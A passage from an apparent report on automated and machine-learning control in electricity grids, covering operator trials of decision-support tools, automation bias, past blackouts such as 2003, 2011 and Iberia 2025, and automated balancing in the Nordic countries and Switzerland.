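|---|---|---|---|
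| High voltage in the north | 591, 0 | 2, 1 | 113, 8 |
| High voltage in the west | 462, 103 | 77, 296 | 0, 0 |
| Line overloads | 417, 630 | 568, 491 | 0, 0 |
| Transformer overload | 468, 918 | 369, 182 | 0, 0 |
| Risk of voltage collapse after losing a line | 605, 721 | 448, 592 | 0, 0 |
| Voltage collapse after losing a transformer | 289, 148 | 203, 370 | 46, 79 |
| Possible blackout | 560, 746 | 565, 876 | 1, 0 |

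The participant was slower with the tool in four of the seven problems. The time of zero is from a problem the participant had seen before and solved from memory. Practice probably had more effect than the tool. When the participant repeated three of the problems without ACAT, the times fell from 462–591 seconds to 150–194 seconds.

The participant did not simply approve ACAT's recommendations. In five problems, trust in ACAT averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, about one point below trust in the written procedures. The participant had good reasons for this distrust. ACAT recommended cutting off customers too often, and the participant solved every problem without cutting off any. It never proposed switching a line or starting an idle power plant, which are common remedies. It also identified places by node number, while operators know substations by name. The participant said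 that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it.

This person did reject bad advice, but the advice broke a rule that every operator knows, which is to cut off customers only as a last resort. A topology action that looks sensible but is based on a wrong line rating would be much harder to recognise as bad.

In one problem, the loss of a transformer threatened a voltage collapse, and the participant found a complete solution in a trial simulation. On the console that stood in for the real grid, the participant then left out one of the switching steps, confident that a single action would be enough, and some equipment stayed outside its limits. Requiring a person to run a study before acting is therefore a weak safeguard unless the software also compares the action with what the person studied.

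### Watching TenneT's control room

Operators in TenneT's control room compared forecasts with live measurements, weather, market prices and maintenance schedules before they made decisions. For the thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators at work on the regional Dutch network during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and spoke with four. Koster concludes that operators need this verification because they are responsible for the result.

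During the visit, the load on one line rose to 110% although the forecast had shown no congestion. The senior operator looked for remedies but waited to act. At 120%, the operator tested two switching options in simulation and found that neither was enough. Redispatch would have taken too long. The operator then tested isolating part of the network, which relieved the line but gave up N-1 security there. The operator did this while arranging redispatch with two producers. The cause turned out to be a plant that had declared zero output but was producing 70 megawatts.

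The operator worked carefully, but they were checking their own ideas, after a line loading had made it obvious that the forecast was wrong. This doesn't show what they would have done with a plausible proposal from a machine and no sign of trouble. People may also be more careful than usual when a researcher is watching.

Koster observed that operators checked less when time was short. They compared sources when their workload allowed it, but during congestion they sometimes watched only the bars that show how heavily each line is loaded, and found that more information got in their way.

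#### Testing GridOptions on its users

TenneT's GridOptions tool had only eight users in 2025, all senior operators. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested all eight in the control room. Each worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded hours and opening the details of a strategy. Four made no mistakes and needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two asked for help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100.

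Three of the eight then used the tool freely on a few larger tasks. They rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and the workload at zero. Two of them had been chosen because they did very well in the first round, so these ratings are probably too favorable. All eight rated trust, and the average was 69. The group had little experience with AI and was neutral about relying on it, but positive about its potential.

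In the recordings, these three operators looked at the overloads in the current layout, added the tool's strategies to the table, picked one that looked good and opened its detailed flows to see which equipment would be heavily loaded. Finally, they opened a drawing of the substation to read off the exact switching actions, though they sometimes skipped this step because they already knew the actions. Skipping the drawing saves time when the strategy is familiar, but an operator could fail to notice a new strategy that differs from the familiar one by a single switch.

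Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tasks contained bad advice. The high scores therefore show that operators can use GridOptions, but not whether they would catch its mistakes. Several team members work for TenneT, including the lead author, who helped develop the tool.

A test with planted errors would need more than one error per operator. If each of the eight operators received one wrong strategy and all eight rejected it, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 31%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.69⁸) that all eight would catch the error. If each operator received ten wrong strategies and missed none, the upper limit would fall to about 4%. But by then the operators would have learned to expect errors and would be checking more than they normally do.

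#### The European test programme

AI4REALNET, the EU-funded project that supported the GridOptions evaluation, plans work that could fill this gap. CORDIS, the EU's information service on research projects, lists 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios covering power grids, railways and air traffic. Some of the measures assess workload and trust. Programs that simulate cyber attacks and equipment failures test how the AI performs under disturbances. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) describe a test platform called InteractiveAI, which shows operators risk warnings and AI suggestions they can adopt.

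Such a platform could record how often people accept good and bad suggestions, how long they take to decide and which screens they open first. Such results for grids are hard to find in published work. The project has so far produced more methods for studying oversight than evidence about how well oversight works.

### When operators ignore good advice

Among the 15 Nordic control room operators in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, past experience with too many tools and outdated systems contributed to hesitation about automation. They also worried about stress and the skills they would need. Air traffic controllers have also been sceptical of automation.

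In the first problem after training, PNNL's participant rated ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the written procedures. Those ratings soon fell and then hardly moved, even when the tool helped. When solving the overloaded transformer problem, the participant checked ACAT's advice repeatedly and took almost twice as long as without it, but changed the grid half as much. Practice doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the score for changes rose from 182 to 285 when the participant later faced the same problem without ACAT.

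Rejecting good advice can do enough harm to cancel the benefit of human approval. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong and *d* the share of those that the operator catches. Let *f* be the share of good proposals that the operator rejects, and *h* the share of those rejections that lead to a bad action instead. Approval prevents more bad actions than it causes only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f × h

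Suppose the tool is wrong 0.5% of the time and the operator catches 60% of its errors. The operator also rejects 5% of the good proposals, and a tenth of those rejections end badly. Over 10,000 proposals, the operator prevents 30 bad actions but causes about 50 bad outcomes. If the tool were wrong 5% of the time, the same operator would prevent 300 bad actions and cause about 48 bad outcomes.

These numbers are invented, and counting actions ignores how serious each one is. Preventing one blackout could easily outweigh 50 slightly worse switching plans. But the calculation shows why a grid operator can't assume that approval makes a very reliable tool safer. To know whether it does, the operator would have to measure *d*, *f* and *h*, and the grid studies so far have measured none of them.

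### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Control room operators want explanations. Koster found that TenneT's forecasts didn't include the cause of a predicted problem, so operators had to work it out themselves. PNNL's participant gave the statement about understanding how ACAT would help with decisions an especially low rating, 1.9 out of 5. With better explanations, people would probably use such tools more.

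An AI's explanations might not help people catch its errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge product reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Those tasks are far from grid control, where an explanation can at least include a claim the operator can test. For example, a power flow study can confirm or refute a tool's claim that opening a coupler will move 60 megawatts from line A to line C.

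Another idea is to offer several options, as GridOptions does, so that operators compare proposals instead of accepting or rejecting one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this makes people less likely to rely on a tool too much or too little. The argument is reasonable, since comparing strategies requires looking at how they differ, but the GridOptions evaluation did not include a single-option version for comparison. Comparing options also won't reveal a mistake they all share. If the forecast leaves out a plant that is producing 70 megawatts, all 20 or 30 strategies rest on that error.

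Koster and colleagues would go further by letting operators shape the search. In their design, an operator facing an outage could restrict the search to one region and ask for an answer within five minutes. With more time, the operator could fix the layout of one substation, have the tool plan the rest, and ask for an alert if conditions moved outside the plan's limits. This is consistent with the car navigation experiment, in which people stayed more aware when they made part of the decision themselves. So far it is only a design, and nobody has reported whether operators who use it catch more errors.

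Confidence warnings would direct operators' attention to the proposals that most need checking. Marot and colleagues have proposed an assistant that sends early alarms when its confidence in an action is low, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that GridOptions still needs a way to quantify uncertainty. The best evidence from grids is discouraging, since the winner of the 2021 competition raised about 80 alarms to predict five blackouts. Operators who receive that many alarms may start to ignore them. Warnings can also worsen automation bias, because people may assume that a proposal without a warning is safe.

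Simulator training has better support, from an experiment on process control, which resembles grid control more than flying or driving does. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports how 24 people managed faults in a simulated plant with the help of an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, although the training didn't entirely remove the risk of overreliance. A grid operator could similarly plant wrong proposals in the simulator sessions that its staff already attend. This could also help to meet the EU AI Act's requirement on automation bias, because staff will probably remember approving a bad switching plan in a simulator better than they remember a slide about automation bias.

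These remedies work only if operators have time to use them. A tool could show the deadline for deciding on each action, which Mussi and colleagues define, and subtract the time a proper check takes. If five minutes remain and a check takes ten, an operator who approves the action can't have checked it properly.

TenneT's shortlist for GridOptions avoids this because operators have studied the strategies in advance. But neither that study nor the daily power flow check can account for a power plant whose declared output is zero but which actually produces 70 megawatts.

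## What failures of automated control are on record?

There appears to be no public record of a machine learning system contributing to a grid disturbance, an unsafe switching action or a costly dispatch error. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because few of them control anything and incident rules don't require reports to state whether one was involved. The failures on record mostly involve conventional software and equipment that had bad data, a wrong model of the grid, or settings that conflicted with other equipment. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 is partly an exception, because people were still switching important voltage equipment by hand even though it needed to respond within seconds.

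### Why learned systems don't appear in the records

NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* summarises failures and near misses at North American companies, and none of the 19 lessons from April 2022 to March 2024 mentions machine learning. In Europe, the published findings on the Iberian blackout and on a smaller one in North Macedonia three weeks later don't mention a machine learning controller either. The Chinese reports on Xinchang, Hangzhou, Jiaxing and Dali describe only successes, and most of their information comes from the companies that run the systems. AI incident databases are unlikely to fill the gap, because volunteers compile them mainly from news reports, which rarely cover a bad set point that causes no outage.

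Learned controllers could have a clean record at this stage even if they were fairly unreliable. Suppose four had each run for a year, with a one-in-ten chance each of causing a serious fault in that time. The chance of no serious faults would be 0.9⁴, or 66%.

#### What companies have to report

Reporting duties depend mostly on how much damage an event does. NERC's event reporting standard, EOP-004, requires a company to report an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of customer demand for at least 15 minutes, or 200 megawatts if the company is small. A company must also report if a control centre completely loses the ability to monitor or control the grid for half an hour. Neither rule would apply if a learned controller opened the wrong coupler and cut off 40 megawatts for ten minutes. Bad advice from a tool would not by itself trigger the second rule either, because the control room could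 still monitor the grid.

European transmission operators classify incidents on a scale whose highest level, 3, denotes a blackout. The operators' association, ENTSO-E, states in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) that an expert panel must investigate a scale 3 incident. Such an incident also triggers a separate inquiry by the regional centres that coordinate grid operators, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*.

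The scale can miss smaller warning signs. The blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces the panel's chapter on classification, which shows that none of the oscillations before the Iberian blackout met any of the criteria. Spanish voltages then exceeded 1.1 times their nominal value for 16 seconds, but a voltage incident has to last more than 30 seconds. The event reached scale 3 only because the whole system collapsed. If a learned controller caused a similar voltage spike and the grid recovered, the spike wouldn't count as a voltage incident.

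Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, developers of those systems will have to report serious incidents, including a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a blackout that ends the same night would count as irreversible.

pv magazine reports that after the Iberian blackout, several generator owners had no fault records and the investigating panel couldn't explain some of the disconnections. A learned controller would be even harder to investigate without a log of its inputs, outputs and the version in use.

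### August 2003: alarms that stopped without warning

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traced the start to northern Ohio, where two separate software problems had left people unaware of how weak the grid had become.

The first problem was at MISO, the Midwest reliability coordinator. Around 12:15, its state estimator stopped giving a usable result because a line had tripped and the software still treated it as in service. With the wrong line status, no set of voltages could fit the measurements well. An analyst switched off the program's automatic runs, corrected the status and got a good result, but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on. By the time someone noticed, at about 14:40, another line had tripped and the model didn't include the change, so the estimator failed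 again. MISO fully restored it at 16:04, two minutes before the uncontrolled cascade began. For most of the afternoon, MISO had no dependable automatic check of what the next outage would do.

The second was at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the local network. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The screens still worked, though slowly, and the control room operators got no warning that the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. The server that ran the alarms failed at 14:41, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the servers but didn't check with the control room whether the alarms were working.

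FirstEnergy then lost three major lines, all because they sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall.

- At 15:05 the first line tripped while carrying only 44% of its rated load.
- At 15:32 the second tripped at 88%.
- At 15:41 the third tripped at 93%.

Neighbouring companies telephoned FirstEnergy about the trouble they could see, but its operators had no alarms to confirm it. They recognised only at about 15:42 that the alarms had failed. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could still have prevented the cascade. Nobody did so, and at 16:06 a distance relay disconnected a fourth major line, although the line had no short circuit. Its current was so high and its voltage so low that the ratio between them resembled that of a distant fault. The blackout then spread across the north-east in about seven minutes.

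The relay followed its settings, so better decisions at that moment would have required different settings. Human supervision failed in the earlier hour, when people in the control room had full authority to act but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to.

### September 2011: schemes that worked separately

The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011 is the clearest example of automatic devices that each followed their own rules and together made the outage worse. *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (FERC and NERC staff, 2012) reconstructs the event.

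The blackout began when a technician in Arizona missed a step while switching equipment at a substation, which tripped a 500-kilovolt line. Losing one line shouldn't have caused a blackout, but the region wasn't N-1 secure that afternoon. The line's power shifted to lower-voltage networks to the north, and within 40 seconds overload relays had disconnected two transformers in California's Coachella Valley. More lines and transformers tripped over the next ten minutes.

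Two protective schemes then finished the job.

1. The first was there to relieve an overloaded line between the Imperial Valley and San Diego. It disconnected generators that supplied San Diego from the east, and then the line itself opened. San Diego now had to draw even more power from the north.
2. That power came through the switchyard of the San Onofre nuclear plant, where a second scheme was set to act if the current passed 8,000 amps. The current did, and the scheme cut every line from San Onofre to San Diego.

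San Diego, part of Arizona and the north of Baja California were cut off from the rest of the grid with far too little generation. Under-frequency load shedding couldn't stop the collapse, and about 2.7 million customers lost power. According to the investigators, nobody, including the owner of the San Onofre scheme, had studied how it would affect the wider grid.

Several companies' models also left out lower-voltage equipment or their neighbours' networks, so their studies didn't show that losing one line in Arizona could overload transformers in California. At the Imperial Irrigation District, which owned the two transformers, the software had warned that losing one would overload the other, but the operator on shift wasn't watching that display.

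A scheme can pass every test of its own logic and still fail in this way, which is presumably part of why NERC's current standard requires the reliability coordinator to check each new scheme against the others. This check would be harder for learned controllers, because a reviewer can read a written scheme's trigger but would have to infer a trained policy's trigger from its behaviour.

### Updates that went wrong

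Smaller failures are more typical of daily operations, and many follow a routine software update. In a case NERC published in September 2023, a company installed its quarterly update of the network model. The area control error, which measures whether an area is generating the right amount of power, then moved outside its expected range. The company found that an error in translating the model had caused automatic generation control (AGC) to send invalid set points to its power stations.

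The failure reached real generators without anyone approving the individual commands, as is normal for automatic generation control (AGC), but it showed up in the program's own performance measure. When power stations receive the wrong instructions, meters that don't depend on the faulty part of the model show the imbalance. A bad topology action might take longer to detect, because a network can run for hours in a poor layout before a second outage reveals the weakness.

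AGC can also fail without a noticeable physical effect. White & Case, a law firm that tracks regulatory filings, describes a Florida company whose AGC ran in the wrong mode for six hours after a software installation. It responded only to frequency and ignored exchanges with neighbours. In the earlier example of an area that exports 20 extra megawatts to support a low frequency, the correct area control error is zero. The wrong mode would give −20, and the program would raise output by another 20 megawatts although the area had already done its share. One area's mistake is small because many areas share the correction. The regional reliability body judged the risk minimal, partly because frequency hadn't deviated unduly.

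A different update stopped AGC altogether. NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020) warns against buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than its reserved memory can hold. It advises companies to run new code in parallel at one control centre long enough to see that it causes no trouble, before that centre takes control and before the other centre gets the update.

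Two more of NERC's lessons would matter for a learned controller.

- **Old data that looked current.** After a company deployed a new network model in an earlier case, its state estimator kept producing solutions from power measurements that had stopped updating. A runtime safety check that relied on this estimator could approve an action for a state of the grid that no longer existed.
- **A test system that was too quiet.** A flaw in antivirus software froze a company's energy management system. The company hadn't seen the flaw in testing, because its test servers read and wrote far fewer files than the live ones.

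A learned controller that needs frequent retraining, like the one in Jiangsu, would go through many more updates than these programs do. Retraining doesn't always involve new code or a new network model, so the risk per update differs. Still, much of what went wrong in these cases was in the surrounding software, which a learned controller would also need.

### A forecast that left Texas short

On 26 February 2008, Texas ran short of power as evening demand rose. Wind output had fallen from about 1,700 megawatts to 300, far less than power companies had scheduled. Demand also grew faster than expected, and some other plants produced less than planned. ERCOT declared an emergency and called on large customers who had agreed to interruptions, reducing demand by about 1,100 megawatts within ten minutes. No other customers lost power.

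*ERCOT Event on February 26, 2008*, a review by Ela and Kirby (2008) for the US laboratory now called NLR, found that ERCOT was already receiving better wind forecasts in a trial with a specialist company. These had predicted the fall well, but ERCOT hadn't yet connected them to its operations, so the control room didn't use them.

As in the earlier example of a 600-megawatt shortfall, a bad input affected the decision about which power stations to commit. A contract for automatic or very fast cuts in demand solved the problem. Running a new tool in shadow mode protects the grid from the tool's mistakes, but this case shows that it also keeps operators from acting on the tool's good predictions. One evening isn't enough to judge whether ERCOT should have used the forecast earlier, because the purpose of a trial is to find out how often the forecast is wrong.

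### April 2025: a collapse too fast for manual switching

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. It was the first blackout in Europe to spread through excessive voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the panel, whose 49 members came from grid operators, regulators and coordination centres.

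Voltage rises when a network has more reactive power than its equipment absorbs. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and generators and shunt reactors can absorb it. Generators can continuously adjust how much they absorb. Shunt reactors are large coils that are either on or off, and grid operators connect them when voltage is high and disconnect them when it is low. In Spain, control room staff switched the reactors by hand.

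Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed account of the final half hour.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second, slower oscillation involves much of continental Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many substations |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and 355 megawatts of generation go with it |
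| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | A further 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The control rooms stopped both oscillations by reducing exports to France and putting lines back into service, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when voltage dipped during the oscillations. By 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

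Then large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required most of them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the active power they produced, whatever the voltage. If they absorbed one megavar for every five megawatts they generated, cutting 500 megawatts would remove 100 megavars of absorption, roughly what one large shunt reactor provides, just as voltage was rising. Each plant that tripped removed more absorption, which raised the voltage further and tripped the next plant.

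#### How much did manual switching matter?

The control room had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first large trip, and another 22 before the two countries fell out of step. In that time, someone had to notice the rise, decide that it would continue, choose reactors and switch them. The panel concluded that the remaining reactors couldn't be connected in time because manual switching requires processing time. An academic commenting for Science Media Centre España also said that manual operating times were incompatible with events this fast.

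Slow switching was only one of several causes, though. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but not that automatic reactors alone would have. Their effect depends heavily on the voltage at which they switch on. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and some generators were required to stay connected only up to that voltage. An automatic reactor set to act at 435 kilovolts might have switched on just as those generators were disconnecting. One set to 420 kilovolts, the usual European limit, would have had a much better chance of helping.

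The companies involved disagree about who was mainly at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argues that reactors are static equipment and can't make up for the continuous voltage control that power stations were supposed to provide. The panel found that several large conventional generators fell short of their reactive power requirements. Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) maintains that the official reports showed the company hadn't failed. The panel took no position on liability.

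EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) puts more weight on how the grid was run. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and both own generators whose performance is in dispute. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the incident. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, put five lines into service and changed two voltage settings on direct-current equipment.

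That pace makes it hard for people to know the grid's current state. Software that checks for dangerous outages typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so several switching actions between runs can make its last result obsolete. EPRI couldn't establish which of these tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed. According to pv magazine, operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and the amount generators supplied. A learned controller connected to the same data would have lacked that figure too.

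Despite their different sponsors and interests, Red Eléctrica and EPRI agree that switching reactors by hand is not a good way to control fast changes in voltage. The better remedy was for generators to respond to voltage automatically. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, argues that the root cause was institutional, because regulation kept renewable plants from using the certified automatic voltage control they already had installed.

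#### Automatic equipment also made it worse

A lot of automatic equipment acted in Spain that day, and some of it sped up the collapse. Protection systems at some plants disconnected them before the voltage reached the level they were required to withstand, or disconnected them instantly, without allowing time for a brief spike to pass. Some small rooftop solar systems also tripped.

The load shedding schemes in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but couldn't prevent the blackout. Engineers design them for a shortage of generation, but here the generators were disconnecting because voltage was too high, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage further. More inertia from spinning machines wouldn't have saved the system either. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes the panel's finding that the two countries would have lost synchronism "even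 with significantly higher inertia values".

#### The automation the panel recommends

The panel recommends that grid operators control shunt reactors automatically and that generators adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible. It also recommends that Spain keep its 400-kilovolt network between 380 and 420 kilovolts, that emergency schemes respond to fast voltage changes as well as falling frequency, and that faster measurements be used to detect oscillations and trigger corrective action. These recommendations are voluntary, but Red Eléctrica says it has implemented many of the reports' measures, including a new voltage control service.

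None of this requires machine learning. ENTSO-E describes the solutions as technically feasible already, and other grid operators use some of them. RTE switches about half of its comparable voltage equipment automatically, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, which is extremely long for a high-voltage network, and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession. Voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the automatic switching helped prevent a collapse. EPRI says that poorly designed schemes can switch too often and create the voltage problems they are supposed to solve.

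North Macedonia's blackout on 18 May 2025 had a similar immediate cause. Its grid was running above the 420-kilovolt limit, and all the transformers between the 400- and 110-kilovolt networks tripped (ENTSO-E, 2026). ENTSO-E mainly recommends measures against high voltage and better coordination between neighbouring grid operators. A device that reacts within seconds is less important when the grid has been above its limit long enough for people to respond.

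### Automated balancing in the Nordic countries

The largest recent move from manual to automatic control in Europe has had documented faults, but none is known to have caused a major disturbance. On 4 March 2025, the grid operators of Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland switched from manual balancing in 60-minute periods to automated balancing in 15-minute periods, according to *Confirmation of mFRR EAM go live March 4th 2025* by Statnett, the Norwegian grid operator. Software now selects the cheapest suitable offers from power plants and large customers to raise or lower their output or demand. Most of these adjustments follow a forecast of the imbalance, and little manual work remains, as Joki-Pesola (2025) explains for Finland's grid operator, Fingrid, in *15 min mFRR energiamarkkina ja vaikutukset tasevastaaville*.

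The Nordic grid operators introduced the mFRR energy activation market cautiously. They planned to start in December 2024 but postponed because safe implementation needed more time, according to eSett's *Postponement of Nordic mFRR Energy Activation Market (mFRR EAM) Go-Live*. They also bought more of the fast reserves that respond automatically to frequency, raising the target from between 200 and 400 megawatts to 500, as MNI's *Nordic TSOs to Increase aFRR Procurement to 500MW* (2025) reports. Statnett's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR)* (2025) explains that they did so because introducing so many new procedures and computer systems at once carried several risks for system security. Statnett also prepared a fallback process in case normal balancing failed.

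The clearest fault came a year later. Fingrid's *Disturbance in mFRR Energy Market Messaging* (2026) reports a failure in message traffic that lasted just over 19 hours, from 19:15 on 13 March 2026 until 14:30 the next day. The failure affected the bids Fingrid received, the activation orders it sent and the data it passed to the shared Nordic platform. The notice mentions no effect on frequency or customers' supply.

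Other technical problems affected prices. Statnett's *Analyse av prisspikre i mFRR EAM og aktuelle tiltak* examines extreme price spikes in the first year. It lists "local fallback" and "heartbeat" (a regular signal that confirms a connection is working) among the contributing causes, so the normal process must have been interrupted at least sometimes. Statnett also names large imbalances, congestion, outages and limits on the bids, so faulty software explains only part of the spikes. Public records of a general suspension, with all four countries returning to manual balancing, are hard to find.

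Fingrid's *Frequency quality analysis 2025* reports that frequency was outside the normal band of 49.9 to 50.1 hertz for 5,218 minutes in 2025, down from 10,571 in 2024. For March to December, the fall from the year before was 54%. Automation doesn't explain all of the improvement, because February 2025, the last full month of manual balancing, was already 59% better than February 2024. Additional fast reserves probably helped as well. The year's three largest disturbances all came from failures of direct-current links, so there is no sign that the new system caused a big one.

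### Five kinds of failure

Most of these events had more than one cause, and the larger ones appear more than once in the table.

| Kind of failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Bad input | MISO's missing line outages in 2003; Texas wind schedules in 2008; a state estimator running on old data; lost messages in Finland in 2026 |
| Wrong model or setting | Invalid AGC set points after a model update; AGC in the wrong mode in Florida; equipment missing from models in 2011 |
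| Uncoordinated automatic actions | Protective schemes around San Diego in 2011; generators tripping one after another in Spain in 2025 |
| A person unaware | FirstEnergy's silent alarms in 2003; the unwatched warning in the Imperial Valley in 2011; hidden reactive power shortfalls in Spain in 2025 |
| Automation missing | Manual reactors and renewable plants without voltage control in Spain in 2025 |

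The table can't show how common each kind is, because blackouts get long investigations while thousands of correct automatic actions get none. Sweden's 35 devices are a rare case in which a success became public. The count is also biased towards older equipment, which has had decades to fail.

Requiring a person to approve each action would have been of limited help in these failures. At FirstEnergy, operators already made the decisions, and they did nothing because their screens showed no reason to act. In Spain, approval would have further delayed a process that was already too slow. Approval might have stopped the invalid AGC set points, but only if someone had checked them against a source other than the faulty model that produced them. The warning in that case came from the area control error, and at FirstEnergy it came from telephone calls from neighbouring operators.

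## Why do grid operators trust some automatic control and not other?

Grid operators mostly say they keep people in charge because a grid can get into situations that no model was trained on, and because their tools leave out things that control room staff know. These reasons explain their caution about topology actions fairly well, but not why Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, let software that relies partly on machine learning call on power plants by itself in May 2025, or why Spain was still switching shunt reactors by hand the month before. Costs, habit and the harm a mistake could do also matter, and no single explanation covers every case.

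### The reasons grid operators give

PJM has been unusually open about its AI trials. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), all PJM employees, expect AI to help dispatchers decide faster, but want people to handle problems that are new to the models, especially in an emergency. They also worry that a model's output may be impossible to explain, and that its accuracy fades as conditions change. One such change came in spring 2020, when pandemic restrictions lowered weekday peak demand in PJM's area by an average of 10.4%.

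Most of PJM's stalled projects stopped before PJM had to decide how much authority to give them. A machine learning model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids did well in tests, but PJM had no staff to maintain it and ended the project. Two other projects looked for anomalies, one in market bids and one in local demand. Both found some, but staff could not act on the results.

Human judgement was the issue in two further projects. One used machine learning to tell from outage requests whether a company was about to energise new equipment. PJM left this task to people because each company's requests needed different preparation, which made the method complicated and possibly biased.

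The other project followed a storm in 2022, when PJM told the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers to prevent cascading outages. Sixteen pieces of transmission equipment were out of service, and PJM had to guard against ten further failures. Its tools and procedures were designed for one possible failure and one overload at a time. A new method calculated the smallest cut in demand that would solve all the problems together, and used machine learning to suggest which circuits to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff decided that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it out.

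Under-frequency load shedding cuts off customers without approval, but in blocks that engineers chose in advance. PJM's new method would produce a different plan for every emergency.

#### What German control rooms still want to check

Germany's four transmission operators were more specific. Lichtinghagen, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *InnOpTEM*, held workshops with their planners and control room operators to find out what a topology tool would need. They then tested four methods on historical data, including one based on reinforcement learning. The methods could probably reduce redispatch, but staff would still have to check their proposals extensively for three problems in particular:

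- A fault on a busbar disconnects everything attached to it, so a new layout changes what a single fault can take out.
- Short-circuit currents depend on the layout too, and the breakers have to be able to interrupt them.
- A topology action can push power into lower-voltage networks.

*Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on a topology action. An optimiser can directly include only four of them, because some are too complex and others lack data. The other ten include stability, wear on switches, the order of the switching steps, staff availability, and plans for restoring the grid after a blackout. German grid operators satisfy many of these by keeping to a default layout that has worked for years, and they have to check the constraints again each time they depart from it.

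Operators have good reason to be cautious about letting a learned controller change the grid's topology, because it could find a layout that is better on every measure in its reward but unacceptable for a reason the reward does not include.

#### From the competition to the real grid

In TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), a set of slides from a conference session, Christian Merz of Elia Group named three obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside competitions. Elia Group, which owns the Belgian transmission operator and the German operator 50Hertz, had to show its business side that the method was worthwhile, get its real network and inconsistent data into the training software, and speed up the power flow calculations. Merz planned to build a search program first and then compare learned controllers with it.

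Davide Barbieri of TenneT described GridOptions as "meant to aid not automate". Operators had to trust and understand its proposals, and TenneT's grid model kept changing.

More recent statements are similar. Koster and colleagues wrote in 2026 that GridOptions still only gives advice, and that operators can't have it refine a proposal. In February 2026, AI4REALNET said that humans remain accountable, but acknowledged that traditional control room tools can be too slow for real-time topology actions.

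Grid companies also have ordinary reasons to refuse a new tool. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that operators may switch off a tool that produces false alarms, and that testing can take years. Once operators rely on a tool for their real-time assessments, the company has to support it day and night, and may have to report itself to NERC if the tool fails for more than 30 minutes.

### Swissgrid's Autopilot

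Swissgrid has given its software more authority than PJM, TenneT or Elia have. When supply and demand differ, Swissgrid activates control energy by having power plants and other providers change their output or consumption at short notice. Control room operators used to decide how much to activate and in which market. Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that they often had too little time to analyse all the data. The Optimizer Autopilot now predicts how much control energy is needed, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them without approval. Operators oversee it and regularly check the results.

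The Autopilot probably combines a learned forecast with an optimiser. Swissgrid's *ML & Optimization Engineer*, a job advertisement for work on the system, mentions both kinds of module. If only the forecast is learned, engineers wrote the rule that chooses the action, and the Autopilot isn't strictly a learned controller. But a learned model's mistakes can still affect power plants without a person relaying them, so the Autopilot is the clearest documented closed-loop use of machine learning by a grid operator outside China.

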